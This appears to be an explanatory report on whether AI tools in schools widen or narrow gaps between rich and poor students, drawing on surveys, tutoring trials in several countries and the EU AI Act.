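A company that builds a tutor on another firm's model usually pays by the token. If one language needs five times as many tokens as another, the same budget will cover a fifth as many lessons. The student also waits longer for each answer, and a long conversation reaches the model's length limit sooner, so the tutor may no longer have access to the start of the lesson. Someone using a free chatbot pays nothing per token but can still face the longer waits and the length limit.

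Developers can fix much of the problem by using a more varied sample and a longer list of tokens. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it published the number of tokens in a short greeting before and after such a change.

| Language | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 |
| Telugu | 159 | 45 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 33 |

In OpenAI's table, Gujarati went from needing 5.4 times as many tokens as English to 1.4 times as many. The table covers only one greeting, in languages OpenAI chose, but it suggests that the extra tokens come largely from engineering choices rather than from the languages themselves.

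### Weaker answers

Models also tend to answer questions less accurately in languages with little written material online. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the model answered 85.5% of a set of multiple-choice exam questions correctly in English but 62% in Telugu. OpenAI translated the questions by machine, so bad translations may have caused some of the errors. In a later test with human translators, OpenAI's o1 model scored about 92% in English and 75% in Yoruba, a language with tens of millions of speakers, mainly in Nigeria.

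Both models are several generations old, and the gaps are probably smaller now. The GPT-4 report also shows how speakers of other languages can benefit from a better model while remaining behind English speakers. In 24 of the 26 other languages OpenAI tested, GPT-4 did better than the previous model had in English.

A student can often get better answers from AI by writing in English, but her results then depend on how well she knows the language. She may misread a word problem, and a model that marks her essay may take off points for non-native phrasing, as the models in Jadhav and colleagues' experiment did.

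UNESCO estimates that 40% of people worldwide can't get an education in a language they speak or understand well. For some of these students, even a mediocre tutor in their own language would be a big improvement. An AI model that translates a textbook or explains a lesson in that language could help them more than it helps an English speaker, provided someone checks that its explanations are right.

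### Most American schools use AI, but fewer train their teachers

Campos and Singleton's survey of principals found that by June 2025, teachers were using AI in 90% of American schools, while 64% of schools had given staff some training on it. Most schools (58%) had no written AI policy, and 76% had no license for an AI tutoring platform. Nearly half encouraged students to use AI within clear rules, and almost as many discouraged it without banning it.

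The 90% is the share of schools, not teachers, where the principal said that teachers used AI, even if only a few did. In 2023–24, about a quarter of English, math and science teachers used AI tools for instruction, according to RAND, an American research organization. The principals also answered from memory, in the winter of 2025–26. Six percent said teachers had been using generative AI by June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. Some of those principals had probably misremembered, though a few teachers may have found earlier tools.

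Campos and Singleton combined seven items into an index of integration:

- the school's written AI policy and how much it covers
- whether the school encourages students to use AI
- how early teachers began using it
- how many administrative tasks the principal uses it for
- how much AI the principal expects the school to use in three years
- whether the school has a license for an AI tutor
- staff training on AI

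Some of these items measure adoption more than integration. For example, a principal who drafts memos with ChatGPT raises the school's score, though this involves no teaching. However, the differences between schools were similar when Campos and Singleton counted only policies, licenses and training.

### Which schools lag behind

Campos and Singleton found that schools one SD more disadvantaged scored 0.07 to 0.11 SD lower on the index, depending on whether they measured disadvantage by subsidized lunches, test scores or neighborhood income. This is a small difference, enough to move an average school from the 50th percentile to the 46th or 47th. The difference is larger between schools at the extremes. One SD in the share of students who qualify for subsidized lunches is about 26 percentage points. At the rate estimated for that measure, a school where 90% of students qualify would score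 about 0.25 SD lower than one where 20% do.

Private schools scored 0.39 to 0.44 SD lower than traditional public schools, a bigger gap than the previous one. Charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, scored 0.23 to 0.33 SD lower. Since private schools often serve well-off families, a low score doesn't necessarily mean their students are missing out. A school with small classes and experienced teachers may have decided it doesn't need much AI.

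Fewer than 2% of the roughly 73,000 principals whom Campos and Singleton invited took part. To check whether the low response rate distorted the results, they randomly offered some principals $5 and others $10 or $20. The larger payments raised the response rate by almost half, from a very low base, and the gaps were similar with and without payment. This is reassuring, but principals who ignored every offer could still differ from those who replied.

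### Why poorer schools integrate less

District size explained about 36% of the disadvantage gap among traditional public schools. When Campos and Singleton compared schools in districts of similar size, the gap shrank from about 0.11 to 0.07 standard deviations. Also accounting for spending per student made little further difference.

A large district can spread the cost of writing an AI policy and developing a training course over more schools. If the two cost $50,000, a district with 50 schools pays $1,000 per school, while a district with two schools pays $25,000 per school. A small district is also less likely to employ someone who can compare AI products, and sellers have less reason to visit it.

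This explanation requires poorer schools to be in smaller districts on average, after accounting for other differences. It doesn't fit every poor school, since Los Angeles has many of them in one very large district. Small districts are also often rural, so remoteness could explain part of the apparent effect of size. Campos and Singleton's estimate of how much size itself matters was imprecise, so the 36% is only approximate.

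Other factors predicted integration but did not explain the gap between rich and poor schools. Schools scored about 0.5 SD higher on integration if their principals thought AI had improved learning, and about 0.2 SD higher if an enthusiastic teacher had promoted AI. If 40% of both rich and poor schools had such a teacher, finding one for each of the remaining schools would raise both groups' average scores by 0.12 SD and leave the gap unchanged.

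The obstacles that principals named, such as cost and teachers' lack of skill, hardly predicted integration. A principal who has tried to train the whole staff may be more aware of the difficulties than one who hasn't started.

All of these results are associations. Principals may favor AI because their schools have integrated it well, rather than the other way around. Schools that keep their teachers for years may find it easier both to raise test scores and to train staff, so the training gap may partly reflect staff turnover.

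### How better AI could widen the gap

Campos and Singleton's model assumes that improvements in AI are worth more to schools that have integrated it. The model also implies that better AI gives schools a reason to integrate it further, which can widen the gap again. A simplified version shows how:

benefit of integration = q × I

cost of integration = c × I² ÷ 2

q is the quality of the AI, I is how far the school integrates it, and c is how expensive integration is for that school. Because the cost rises with the square of I, each step costs more than the one before. A school gains from integrating further as long as q is greater than c × I, so it stops at I = q ÷ c, where its benefit minus its cost is q² ÷ (2c).

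Suppose c is 1 for a school in a large district and 2 for a school in a small one.

| Quality of AI | Integration, large district | Integration, small district | Net benefit, large | Net benefit, small | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the quality of AI doubles and the small district's school and the large district's school both double their integration of it, each benefits four times as much. The gap between them also becomes four times as large, even though neither school has done anything wrong.

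The result depends on integration costs staying the same. Better AI might reduce them. For instance, if an AI tutor could detect that a student was copying answers, teachers might need less training to prevent it. If that lowered c from 2 to 1.2 for the small district's school, its net benefit at the higher quality would be about 1.67, and the gap would be about 0.33 instead of 1. In the Turkish trial mentioned earlier, the developers built guardrails into one version of the chatbot. Campos and Singleton treat this as an example of integration, but a poor school could get the same guardrails just by choosing that version.

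Their survey is only weak evidence for the assumption. Principals whose schools scored one standard deviation higher on the index were 11.7 percentage points more likely to say that AI had improved learning, but an enthusiastic principal might well both do more to integrate AI and be quicker to believe it works. Better evidence would come from giving the same upgrade to schools that had trained their teachers and schools that hadn't, then testing the students.

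### Teacher training in rich and poor districts

The share of American districts that had trained teachers on AI rose from 23% in 2023 to 48% in 2024, according to RAND figures that K-12 Dive reports. In fall 2024, 67% of low-poverty districts and 39% of high-poverty districts had done so. RAND also found that in the 2023–24 school year, 25% of principals in the lowest-poverty schools reported having guidance on AI, compared with 13% in the highest-poverty schools.

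Education Week (2025) reports that RAND used districts' plans to project that nearly all low-poverty districts, but only about six in ten high-poverty districts, would have offered training by fall 2025. A later Center on Reinventing Public Education presentation on early adopters (CRPE, 2026) gives figures of 87% for high-income districts and 62% for low-income ones. It cites RAND's 2025 report, so these may also be projections.

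If the newer figures are right, the gap between poor and better-off districts narrowed only slightly, from 28 percentage points to 25. The share without training fell by about three-fifths among better-off districts, from 33% to 13%, but by less than two-fifths among poor ones, from 61% to 38%. Poor districts therefore make up a growing share of the districts that still offer no training.

These gaps look much larger than the one Campos and Singleton found. One reason may be that RAND surveyed districts, so a district with two schools counts as much as one with a hundred. If small, poor districts are the least likely to offer training, the gap will be wider when counted by district than by school. RAND also compared districts grouped by poverty, while Campos and Singleton's figure is for a one-standard-deviation difference.

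Most AI training for teachers is limited. CRPE reports that 55% of teachers had received some from their school or district, but only 2% had received a substantial amount. A district that held a single one-hour session could count as having trained its teachers, so the 87% may include many schools where teachers learned little. A poor district that trained a few teachers thoroughly might do more for its students than a rich one that only showed all its teachers a video.

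### Do richer or poorer teenagers use AI more?

Two reports on AI use at home seem to conflict on whether richer or poorer teens use it more for schoolwork. For *How Teens Use and View AI*, a Pew Research Center report, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, and one parent of each, in fall 2025. Teens from the poorest households were almost three times as likely as those from the richest to do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. But in the RAND report *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More*, Diliberti (2026) found that higher-income parents use AI more and encourage their teenagers to use it more. She describes this as contributing to an income gap, with richer teens using AI more for school.

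Pew's own survey contains both patterns.

| Household income | Teens who do all or most schoolwork with a chatbot's help | Parents who say their teen uses chatbots | Parents who talk with their teen about chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $30,000 | 20% | 42% | 43% |
| $30,000 to $74,999 | 15% | 42% | 50% |
| $75,000 or more | 7% | 54% | 56% |

The simplest explanation is that using chatbots at all is different from relying on them heavily. Suppose 50 of every 100 poorer teens and 65 of every 100 richer ones use chatbots for schoolwork, and 20 of the poorer teens and seven of the richer ones rely on them for most of it. Richer teens are then more likely to be users, but 40% of the poorer users are heavy users, compared with 11% of the richer ones. A survey about any use and a survey about heavy use would show opposite income gaps, and both would be correct.

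The surveys also covered different periods. Diliberti used surveys of about 1,000 parents and 1,800 teens aged 12 to 18 from 2025 and 2026, when AI use was rising fast. Between May and December 2025, the share of middle school, high school and college students who used AI for homework rose from 48% to 62%, according to MeriTalk's *AI Use for Homework Jumps, Schools Urged to Clarify Rules* (2026). By October 2026, four in five teens were using chatbots for schoolwork and emotional support, according to a survey reported in Chatterjee's *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (2026). If richer teens simply started earlier, the gap in whether teens use AI at all will shrink as nearly everyone becomes a user, but the gap in heavy reliance could remain.

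Parents' reports of their children's AI use are also unreliable. In Pew's survey, 51% of parents said their teen used chatbots, while 64% of teens said they did. Parents who use AI themselves probably find it easier to notice when their children do, and Diliberti found that these parents tend to be richer. Some of the apparent gap in use between richer and poorer children may therefore come from differences in what their parents know.

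The same doubt applies to a University of Southern California survey of parents, described in CRPE's *AI Is Moving Fast—But School Responses and Parent Opinions Are Not* (2025). In spring 2025, more than 40% of the highest-income parents said their teenagers had used AI for school, compared with 19% of the lowest-income parents. The gap had doubled in a year, from 12 to 24 points. Some of that increase may have come from richer parents learning about AI faster than poorer ones. Diliberti's study also surveyed teens, so it doesn't depend only on what parents notice.

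Pew's survey provides little information about teens who are offline, because the polling company gives internet access, and a device if necessary, to panel members who don't have them. The question also doesn't distinguish students who copy a chatbot's answers from those who ask it to explain each problem. A teenager whose parents work in the evenings may use a chatbot for most assignments because nobody else is there to help. Whether that harms her learning depends on which kind of help she gets and what she would have done without it.

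The College Board, which runs the SAT entrance exam, found that higher-achieving high school students were more likely to report using generative AI often for schoolwork. This doesn't show that AI raised their grades, because these students may just do more schoolwork or know better what to ask.

### Race

Black and Hispanic teens use chatbots for schoolwork more than white teens do. In Pew's survey, 60% of Black teens, 62% of Hispanic teens and 49% of white teens had done so at least once. Black and Hispanic teens were also about three times as likely as white teens to do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help (18% and 16%, compared with 6%). Black teens were the most confident users, with about 37% extremely or very confident, compared with 26% of Hispanic teens and 23% of white teens.

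McClain and colleagues report race and income separately, so part of the gap in heavy reliance may be due to income. But income is a poor explanation for the gap in whether teens use chatbots at all. Black and Hispanic families have lower incomes on average, so if use rose with income, their children would use chatbots less than white teens. Parents' attitudes may matter. The College Board found that Black and Hispanic parents were the most likely to say it was better for students to use AI than not. So were parents with graduate degrees, who tend to have high incomes. Black students probably don't need encouragement from schools to try AI, and advice on when to work without it might be more useful.

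### Who teaches the students

Only 19% of students said a teacher had trained them to use AI for schoolwork, according to CRPE's 2026 figures. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) describes a national survey which found that teens rarely receive safety guidelines and that AI education lags behind AI use.

Schools don't tell parents much about their AI policies either. In the University of Southern California survey, 83% of families with a child in secondary school said that the school had not communicated an AI policy or that they didn't know whether it had, as did 96% of families with a child in elementary school. Parents then have to work out the rules themselves, which is easier for those who use AI at work.

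In Pew's survey, 59% of parents earning under $30,000 were comfortable with AI for schoolwork, the same share as among those earning $75,000 or more. The two groups differed in how many had talked with their teen about chatbots. Pew didn't record what they said, and a parent who has never used a chatbot may have little advice to give. Lessons at school would also reach teenagers from poorer families, but their schools are less likely to have trained the teachers who would give the lessons.

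## What AI tutoring does to achievement gaps

A teenager who does most of her homework with a chatbot may be learning from it or just copying its answers. Researchers can tell which by testing students afterwards without the chatbot. They have run three kinds of experiment: some add AI to ordinary teaching, some give it to a teacher or tutor, and a few use it to replace a person's time. A school that wants to cut staff needs evidence from the last kind, which is the rarest.

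### Answers or hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) compared two chatbots at a large Turkish high school in fall 2023. Nearly 1,000 students from about 50 classrooms in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute math sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practiced with an ordinary GPT-4 chat interface, another with a version that used teachers' guidance to give hints instead of answers, and the rest with textbooks and no AI. The table gives the results reported in KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

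| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Later test without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Hint-giving chatbot | 127% more | no difference |

These are relative changes, so a student who would have scored 60 out of 100 without AI would score about 50 after practicing with the ordinary chatbot. A school that looked only at practice results would have thought both chatbots were a great success. The hints prevented the harm, but students learned no more than they would have by practicing alone. The trial is therefore better evidence for guardrails than for AI tutoring. Its main results are averages, so they don't show whether weaker students lost more.

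Withholding answers isn't always best, though. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment with 199 American college students in which those who immediately got the correct answer with an explanation did better on a later test than those who had to work through hints first.

Outside experiments, students also seem to skip practice. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper that FutureEd describes, used 3.2 million records from the math program ALEKS. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs. When they later worked on both types under supervision, their odds of getting the pasteable ones right had fallen by about 25% relative to the others. A general decline in math would not explain this difference, because it would have affected both types.

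Heavy reliance on chatbots could widen the achievement gap between rich and poor students, since poorer teenagers are more likely to do most of their schoolwork with one. Pew found that 20% of teenagers in the poorest households do so, compared with 7% in the richest. If such reliance lowered a student's achievement by 0.10 standard deviations (SD), the average loss would be 0.020 SD in the poorest group and 0.007 SD in the richest. The gap would grow by only 0.013 SD, although each student who relied on chatbots would lose much more.

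### After-school lessons in Nigeria

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes a World Bank trial of a chatbot with students who would otherwise have had no extra help. The trial offered an after-school English program to first-year senior secondary students, typically aged 15, at nine public schools in Benin City. About half signed up. A lottery gave places to 657 of them and left 671 with only their regular lessons.

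The program ran for six weeks in mid-2024, with two 90-minute sessions a week. Students worked in pairs, sharing a computer, and used Microsoft Copilot, which was free and ran on GPT-4. Teachers supplied an opening prompt for each topic and kept students on task, but did not teach the lesson.

Students who won a place scored 0.24 SD higher in English. They also scored 0.21 SD higher on the school's own English exam, which covered material from outside the program. (The study's headline figure of 0.31 SD includes questions about AI and digital skills, which the control group had less reason to know.)

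The program offered up to 18 hours of extra English, of which students received about 13 at the average attendance of 72%, while the control group received none. Supervised English practice without a chatbot might have produced some of the gain. The comparison is still useful to a ministry whose computer labs stand empty after school, because the realistic alternative may be no extra English at all.

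The size of the effect is uncertain. Only 64% of the program group and 50% of the control group took the final test, and such unequal losses can bias the result in either direction. Without the largest school, the estimated effect falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD, and the confidence interval includes zero. De Simone and colleagues also project a gain of up to 2.2 SD from a full school year, which would move an average student past about 98% of their classmates. They multiplied 0.031 SD per session by 72 sessions, although nobody in the trial attended more than 12.

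In the study by De Simone and colleagues, students at every level gained, but those with better earlier results and those from better-off families gained more. Students with better earlier results also attended more sessions. The researchers heard that many poorer students had hardly used a computer before, so a few computer lessons beforehand might reduce the difference. Girls gained more than boys, but this may reflect one girls-only school that had been doing badly.

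A larger trial in Sierra Leone found a similar pattern. For eight weeks, teachers of 1,423 students in grades 7 and 8 used Google's Gemini in half of their math lessons. The teachers set the goals and led class discussions, while students worked with Gemini in pairs. According to Walker and colleagues, scores rose by 0.26 SD compared with standard lessons, and stronger students again gained more. The lessons were already on the timetable, so extra time can't explain this result.

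In both countries, AI widened gaps among the students who used it. It may also have narrowed the larger gap between these students and students in countries where schools have more money.

### Helping weaker tutors

Tutor CoPilot is an AI tool that advises human tutors, and students never see it. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested it with a company that tutors children in math by text chat. The 1,013 students were in grades 3 to 6 in a school district in the southern United States. Two-thirds were economically disadvantaged, and the district had selected students who were below grade level.

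The researchers randomly assigned 783 tutors to work with or without the tool for about seven weeks in spring 2024. When a student made a mistake, a tutor with the tool could press a button to get several suggested replies, such as a hint or a simpler version of the problem. The tutor could edit a suggestion, ask for another or ignore them all. The next table shows how often students passed the short quiz at the end of a session.

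| Tutors | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 66% |
| Less experienced | 61% | 68% |
| Lower-rated | 56% | 65% |

Students of the lower-rated tutors who had the tool did at least as well as students of the higher-rated tutors who didn't. This strongly supports the optimists' claim that AI can spread scarce expertise. Consistent with this, tutors with the tool more often asked students to explain their thinking and less often offered generic praise. An earlier summary from Stanford's National Student Support Accelerator reported that students who started with low or middling achievement benefited most.

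Wang and colleagues estimate that access to the tool raised the pass rate by 4 percentage points, while using it raised the rate by 14, which implies that tutors used it in only about 29% of sessions (4 ÷ 14).

The trial found no significant gain on the end-of-year math test. It had little chance of finding one, because the company kept switching students between tutors with and without the tool. Wang and colleagues instead offer a rough estimate for a year of 30 sessions:

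30 sessions × 0.04 more quizzes passed per session × 0.02 SD per quiz = 0.024 SD

This is a very small gain, and the estimate assumes that passing another quiz causes the higher test scores that usually go with it. But the tool costs only about $20 per tutor per year. If poor schools tend to have the least experienced tutors, the tool could narrow the gap between rich and poor students, though the trial didn't test this.

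An experiment with teachers had the opposite result. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a draft study described by FutureEd, covered 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a Turkish private school chain in spring 2025. Some of the teachers got a chatbot for tasks such as planning lessons and writing materials. Average exam scores didn't change, but students became less motivated, and scores fell among students whose teachers had previously been below average.

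Tutor CoPilot suggested a sentence or two to a tutor who was already looking at a student's mistake, while the Turkish teachers mostly had the chatbot write whole worksheets and lesson notes, which they changed little. A weak teacher may benefit from a good suggestion but be less able to spot a bad worksheet. Alp Sungu, who led the study, thinks the teachers used AI to replace their own work rather than improve it.

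### Two years with Khanmigo

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, ran what they believe is the largest and longest trial of an AI tutor in public schools. It covered 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, where students who are behind in math attend daily small-group remedial sessions. In randomly chosen grades, students used these sessions for Khan Academy exercises, with the AI tutor Khanmigo one click away. Khanmigo offered hints and questions but not answers. In the other grades, the sessions continued as before, with some other practice software in use at 14 of the 18 schools.

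The program raised math scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. The effect was close to zero in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second, when students practiced more. Students in these sessions started about 0.67 SD below the average for their grade, so a gain of 0.08 SD would close about an eighth of that gap in a year if their classmates didn't gain from the program too.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, emphasizes a larger gain of 0.14 SD from a full year of participation. Oreopoulos and Low reach this figure by dividing the second-year effect by the share of students still in the remedial sessions, about 61%. The calculation assumes that students who caught up and left kept no benefit from the program. If they kept some, 0.14 SD is too high.

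Khanmigo itself may have contributed very little. In the second year, 96% of 563 students sent it at least one message, but the typical student used it on only a third of practice days and asked for its help in 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. The next table shows what students sent.

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| A number or short answer without explanation | 39% |
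| A click on a suggested prompt | 24% |
| A math question or a step of reasoning | 15% |
| "idk", a request for the answer and similar | 13% |
| Off-task, such as asking for a joke | 9% |

The short answers may be less lazy than they look, because Khanmigo asks questions that call for a short answer.

Practice alone could explain the gains. In the second year, students averaged about 10.8 hours of practice before their tests. Oreopoulos and Low cite research on Khan Academy without the AI tutor, in which each hour of practice per year was associated with a gain of 0.0047 SD on average and 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that used it best. At those rates, 10.8 hours would produce a gain of 0.05 to 0.09 SD, and the actual gain was 0.08 SD.

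To isolate what the AI adds, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (*Making AI Tutoring Productive*, 2026) gave more than 6,000 students in the same district one class period on another math program, with or without an AI tutor. Students with AI were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake, but they worked more slowly and got through fewer questions. A week later, the AI group did not do significantly better overall. The most promising result came from students who had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. Among them, the AI group scored about 3 percentage points higher on a question about the first topic they had practiced, though the difference was only marginally significant. The rule may have helped because a student who copied one answer still had to solve the next problem.

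### When only keen students use it

Students in the Tennessee trial had to practice, but when schools leave it to students, most practice very little. Khan Academy recommends 30 minutes a week, but its *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms* reports average use of 10 to 15 minutes among about 200,000 American students. In a Stanford study of another AI tutor, which LA School Report describes, students were supposed to do an hour a week but averaged about two minutes in one district and five in another.

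Companies can make a product look much more effective by reporting results only for students who used it as recommended. Suppose 50 of a school's 1,000 students use an AI tutor as recommended. These students are keen and would have finished the year 0.20 SD ahead of their classmates without the tutor, which adds another 0.10 SD. Comparing them with the other students would show a difference of 0.30 SD, three times the tutor's real effect. The average gain across the school would be only 0.005 SD, because 95% of the students gained nothing.

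If 40 of the 50 users were in the stronger half of the school, that half would gain an average of 0.008 SD and the weaker half 0.002 SD. The gap would grow by a trivial 0.006 SD. The larger loss is that the other 950 students missed a benefit the school had paid for. If use later spread mainly among strong students, the gap would become more serious.

A randomized trial avoids the mistake if it counts everyone who was offered the tool, as the trials in Nigeria and Tennessee did. But the Nigerian result applies only to students who volunteered. Their earlier grades were slightly better than other students' in one term and worse in the next, so they were not clearly the strongest students, but they may have been the most willing to stay after school. *Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (2026) warns that results from trials with volunteers, extra training and high targets for use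 may not carry over to ordinary classrooms.

Supervised time can raise students' use of learning software. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal studied 83 government boarding schools in India that all had Khan Academy (*How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*). Supervised sessions raised use from 7 to 47 minutes a week and math scores by almost half a standard deviation, with gains for both weaker and stronger students. This is only indirect evidence about AI tutors, because the study tested supervised practice. In Tennessee, supervision got students to practice but not to talk to Khanmigo. When Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically in January 2026, the share of sessions in which students sent a message didn't noticeably change.

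### Other trials and attempts to average them

Two other trials from 2026 report larger gains. One of them, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), reports a gain of 0.32 SD, measured mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams. The confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.59 SD, so the true effect could be small or very large.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) tested the AI tutor Medly with British students preparing for GCSE science exams. Medly users scored 0.33 SD higher than a control group that revised as usual. But only 644 of the 929 students who took the first test took the second, and the dropout rate was higher in the control group (33%) than among Medly users (28%).

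A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, would normally help to settle such differences. Oreopoulos and Low review research that puts typical gains from older math software at 0.05 to 0.20 SD, and a meta-analysis of intelligent tutoring systems, the software tutors that came before chatbots, found similar averages. Human tutoring averages about 0.3 SD. Chatbot studies are harder to average. De Simone and colleagues cite reviews that criticize many of them for poorly defined control groups, a lack of objective tests and no check on whether the sample was large enough. An average could also combine results measured with AI and without it, such as the Turkish trial's 48% gain with AI and 17% loss without it.

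Walker and colleagues don't calculate an average. Of the 52 papers in Stanford's current review, 42 cover tools for students, but most of the newer ones involve college students. The review found little new evidence on whether AI narrows or widens inequality, and none on whether gains last.

### Replacing a person

In nearly all these trials, students kept their teachers. The trials therefore measure what AI adds to a person's work, and a school that wants to replace the person also has to know what it would lose:

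effect of replacing a person = gain from adding AI − what the person contributes alongside AI

Suppose that adding an AI tutor to a teacher's class raises scores by 0.10 SD, and that students with both score 0.25 SD higher than students with only the AI tutor. Replacing the teacher with the AI tutor would then lower scores by 0.15 SD, even though the trial of the AI tutor succeeded. The same problem applies to Tutor CoPilot, which has no effect unless a human tutor uses it.

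*Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026) describes research by Gurung and colleagues that compared students who had both a human tutor and an AI tutor with students who had only the AI. On average, the human tutors made no significant difference to state test scores. But students who had started one standard deviation below the mean gained 0.15 standard deviations more when they also had a human tutor. These students also used the AI tutor less than stronger students did.

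If a district dropped its human tutors, its weaker students would lose 0.15 SD, about twice what the whole Khan Academy program added in its better year. A district that looked only at the average would miss this loss and conclude that it didn't need the tutors. The paper suggests a sensible compromise in which human tutors approach weaker students without waiting to be asked, while stronger students ask for help when they need it. This would save some staff time while keeping human help for the students who benefit most from it.

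Human help doesn't always raise scores, though. Oreopoulos and Low cite an American trial of an AI reading program in which tutors' encouragement led children to use the program more but didn't improve their reading.

AI seems able to replace teachers for some tasks. In a year-long trial with about 19,000 Brazilian students, AI feedback on practice essays improved their writing, and additional feedback from human graders didn't improve it further. A trial with 391 German students found no significant difference between feedback from GPT-4 and from teachers. But marking is a small part of a teacher's job, and the students still had teachers for the rest.

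In a British trial with 165 students, AI wrote messages to students who had made math mistakes, and an expert tutor checked every message before it was sent. Students did at least as well with these messages as with human tutors, and were better at applying what they had learned to new topics. If checking a message takes less time than writing one, a tutor could help more students this way.

The effect of educational software also depends on how much teaching time it displaces. The Overdeck Family Foundation describes a large trial in Russia in which using such software for about 45 minutes a week improved learning. At about 90 minutes, the software took time from ordinary teaching, and the additional benefit shrank or became negative.

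Comparing the cost of the software with that of human tutoring can also mislead. Khan Academy with Khanmigo cost about $15 per student per year, but that figure leaves out the teacher who ran each session, whom the district was already paying. Intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars and produces gains of 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. Oreopoulos and Low say their results are not an argument for replacing tutors or teachers.

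The closest evidence on students without a teacher comes from Ghana, where students who used an AI math tutor on a phone for an hour a week gained about 0.36 standard deviations. They worked independently during that hour but still had their usual math classes, so the result doesn't show that the tutor would work as well without those classes.

### Who gained most

A 2018 experiment helps explain why some tools favor weaker students. Eight American teachers wore smart glasses that showed them which students were struggling with a math program. The teachers spent more time with those students, and the gap between weaker and stronger students narrowed. The trial involved 286 students and lasted only an hour of class time.

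The other was a five-month Python course for 770 high school students in Taiwan. All had the same AI tutor, but for one group, software chose the order of the exercises based on how each student was working. That group scored 0.15 SD higher on an exam taken without AI, and beginners and students at lower-ranked schools gained the most. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that these students got somewhat harder questions on average, so easier work does not explain their gains.

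| Use of AI | Who did better | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Smart glasses for teachers, United States | Weaker students | Narrowed |
| Human tutors alongside AI, United States | Weaker students | Narrowed, compared with AI alone |
| Tutor CoPilot, United States | Students of weaker tutors | Narrowed between tutors |
| Adaptive exercises, Taiwan | Beginners, lower-ranked schools | Narrowed |
| After-school chatbot, Nigeria | Stronger and better-off students | Widened |
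| Gemini in math lessons, Sierra Leone | Stronger students | Widened |
| ChatGPT while learning to program, Germany and the Netherlands | Students who already knew more | Widened |
| Chatbot for teachers, Turkey | Students of stronger teachers | Widened |
| Khanmigo, United States | Unclear | Too imprecise to tell |

Where gaps narrowed, a person or a program usually identified who was struggling and responded, or offered advice when someone made a mistake. Where gaps widened, the user had to know what to ask and judge whether the answer was good, which is harder for someone who knows less. This explanation fits the results, but it comes from comparing trials that differ in many other ways. It also has exceptions. In one American experiment with ChatGPT, college students with lower grades or less prior knowledge gained as much as the others, while those who were better at working with AI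 gained more.

The "unclear" result for Khanmigo leaves open whether some students gained more than others. A trial's estimate of the difference in effect between two equal halves of its students is about half as precise as its estimate of the average effect. The margin of error on Khanmigo's average effect per term was about 0.04 SD, so the margin on a difference between halves would be roughly 0.07 SD. One half could have gained 0.07 SD more than the other in a term without the trial clearly detecting it, even though the average effect was only 0.04 SD. Measuring the difference as precisely as the average would take about four times as many students.

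Evidence on income is even scarcer. Walker and colleagues' list of main findings from their 52 papers includes several on differences by earlier achievement, but none on differences by family income, sex or home language. The Nigerian trial compared students by family background, but all of them attended public schools in one city. A trial to find out whether AI tutoring narrows the gap between rich and poor students would have to include enough of both, give them the same tool and test them without it.

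## Laws, official guidance and bans

Lawmakers have had to write rules for AI in schools without knowing which uses widen the gap between rich and poor students. Most binding rules address the narrower problem of unfair decisions about individual students. Neither the European Union's AI Act nor American civil-rights law requires a school to show that an AI tutor helps its poorest students. Local bans and official advice come closer to addressing learning gaps, but governments and schools can easily reverse or ignore these measures.

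### Europe's high-risk list

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets strict duties for a longer list of "high-risk" uses. Four of the high-risk uses are in education: deciding who gets into a school or university, evaluating what students have learned, deciding what level of education someone can enter, and watching for cheating during tests. Evaluating what students have learned is high-risk even if the software uses the result only to steer a student's learning, so the list covers most adaptive tutors.

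| Use of AI | On the high-risk list? |
|---|---|
| Ranking applicants to a university | Yes |
| Marking exams or essays | Yes |
| Estimating what a student knows and choosing the next exercise | Yes |
| Monitoring an exam by webcam | Yes |
| Checking homework for AI-written text | Unclear, since the list mentions cheating only "during tests" |
| Scoring a student's risk of dropping out | Unclear, unless the score affects admission or placement |
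| Explaining a topic, making flashcards or translating a text | No |
| Drafting a lesson plan | No |

A chatbot that explains photosynthesis is not on the list as long as it doesn't assess the student. Whether a tool is listed depends on the purpose its developer intended. If a school uses a general chatbot to mark exams, the school may take on the developer's duties, which few schools could meet.

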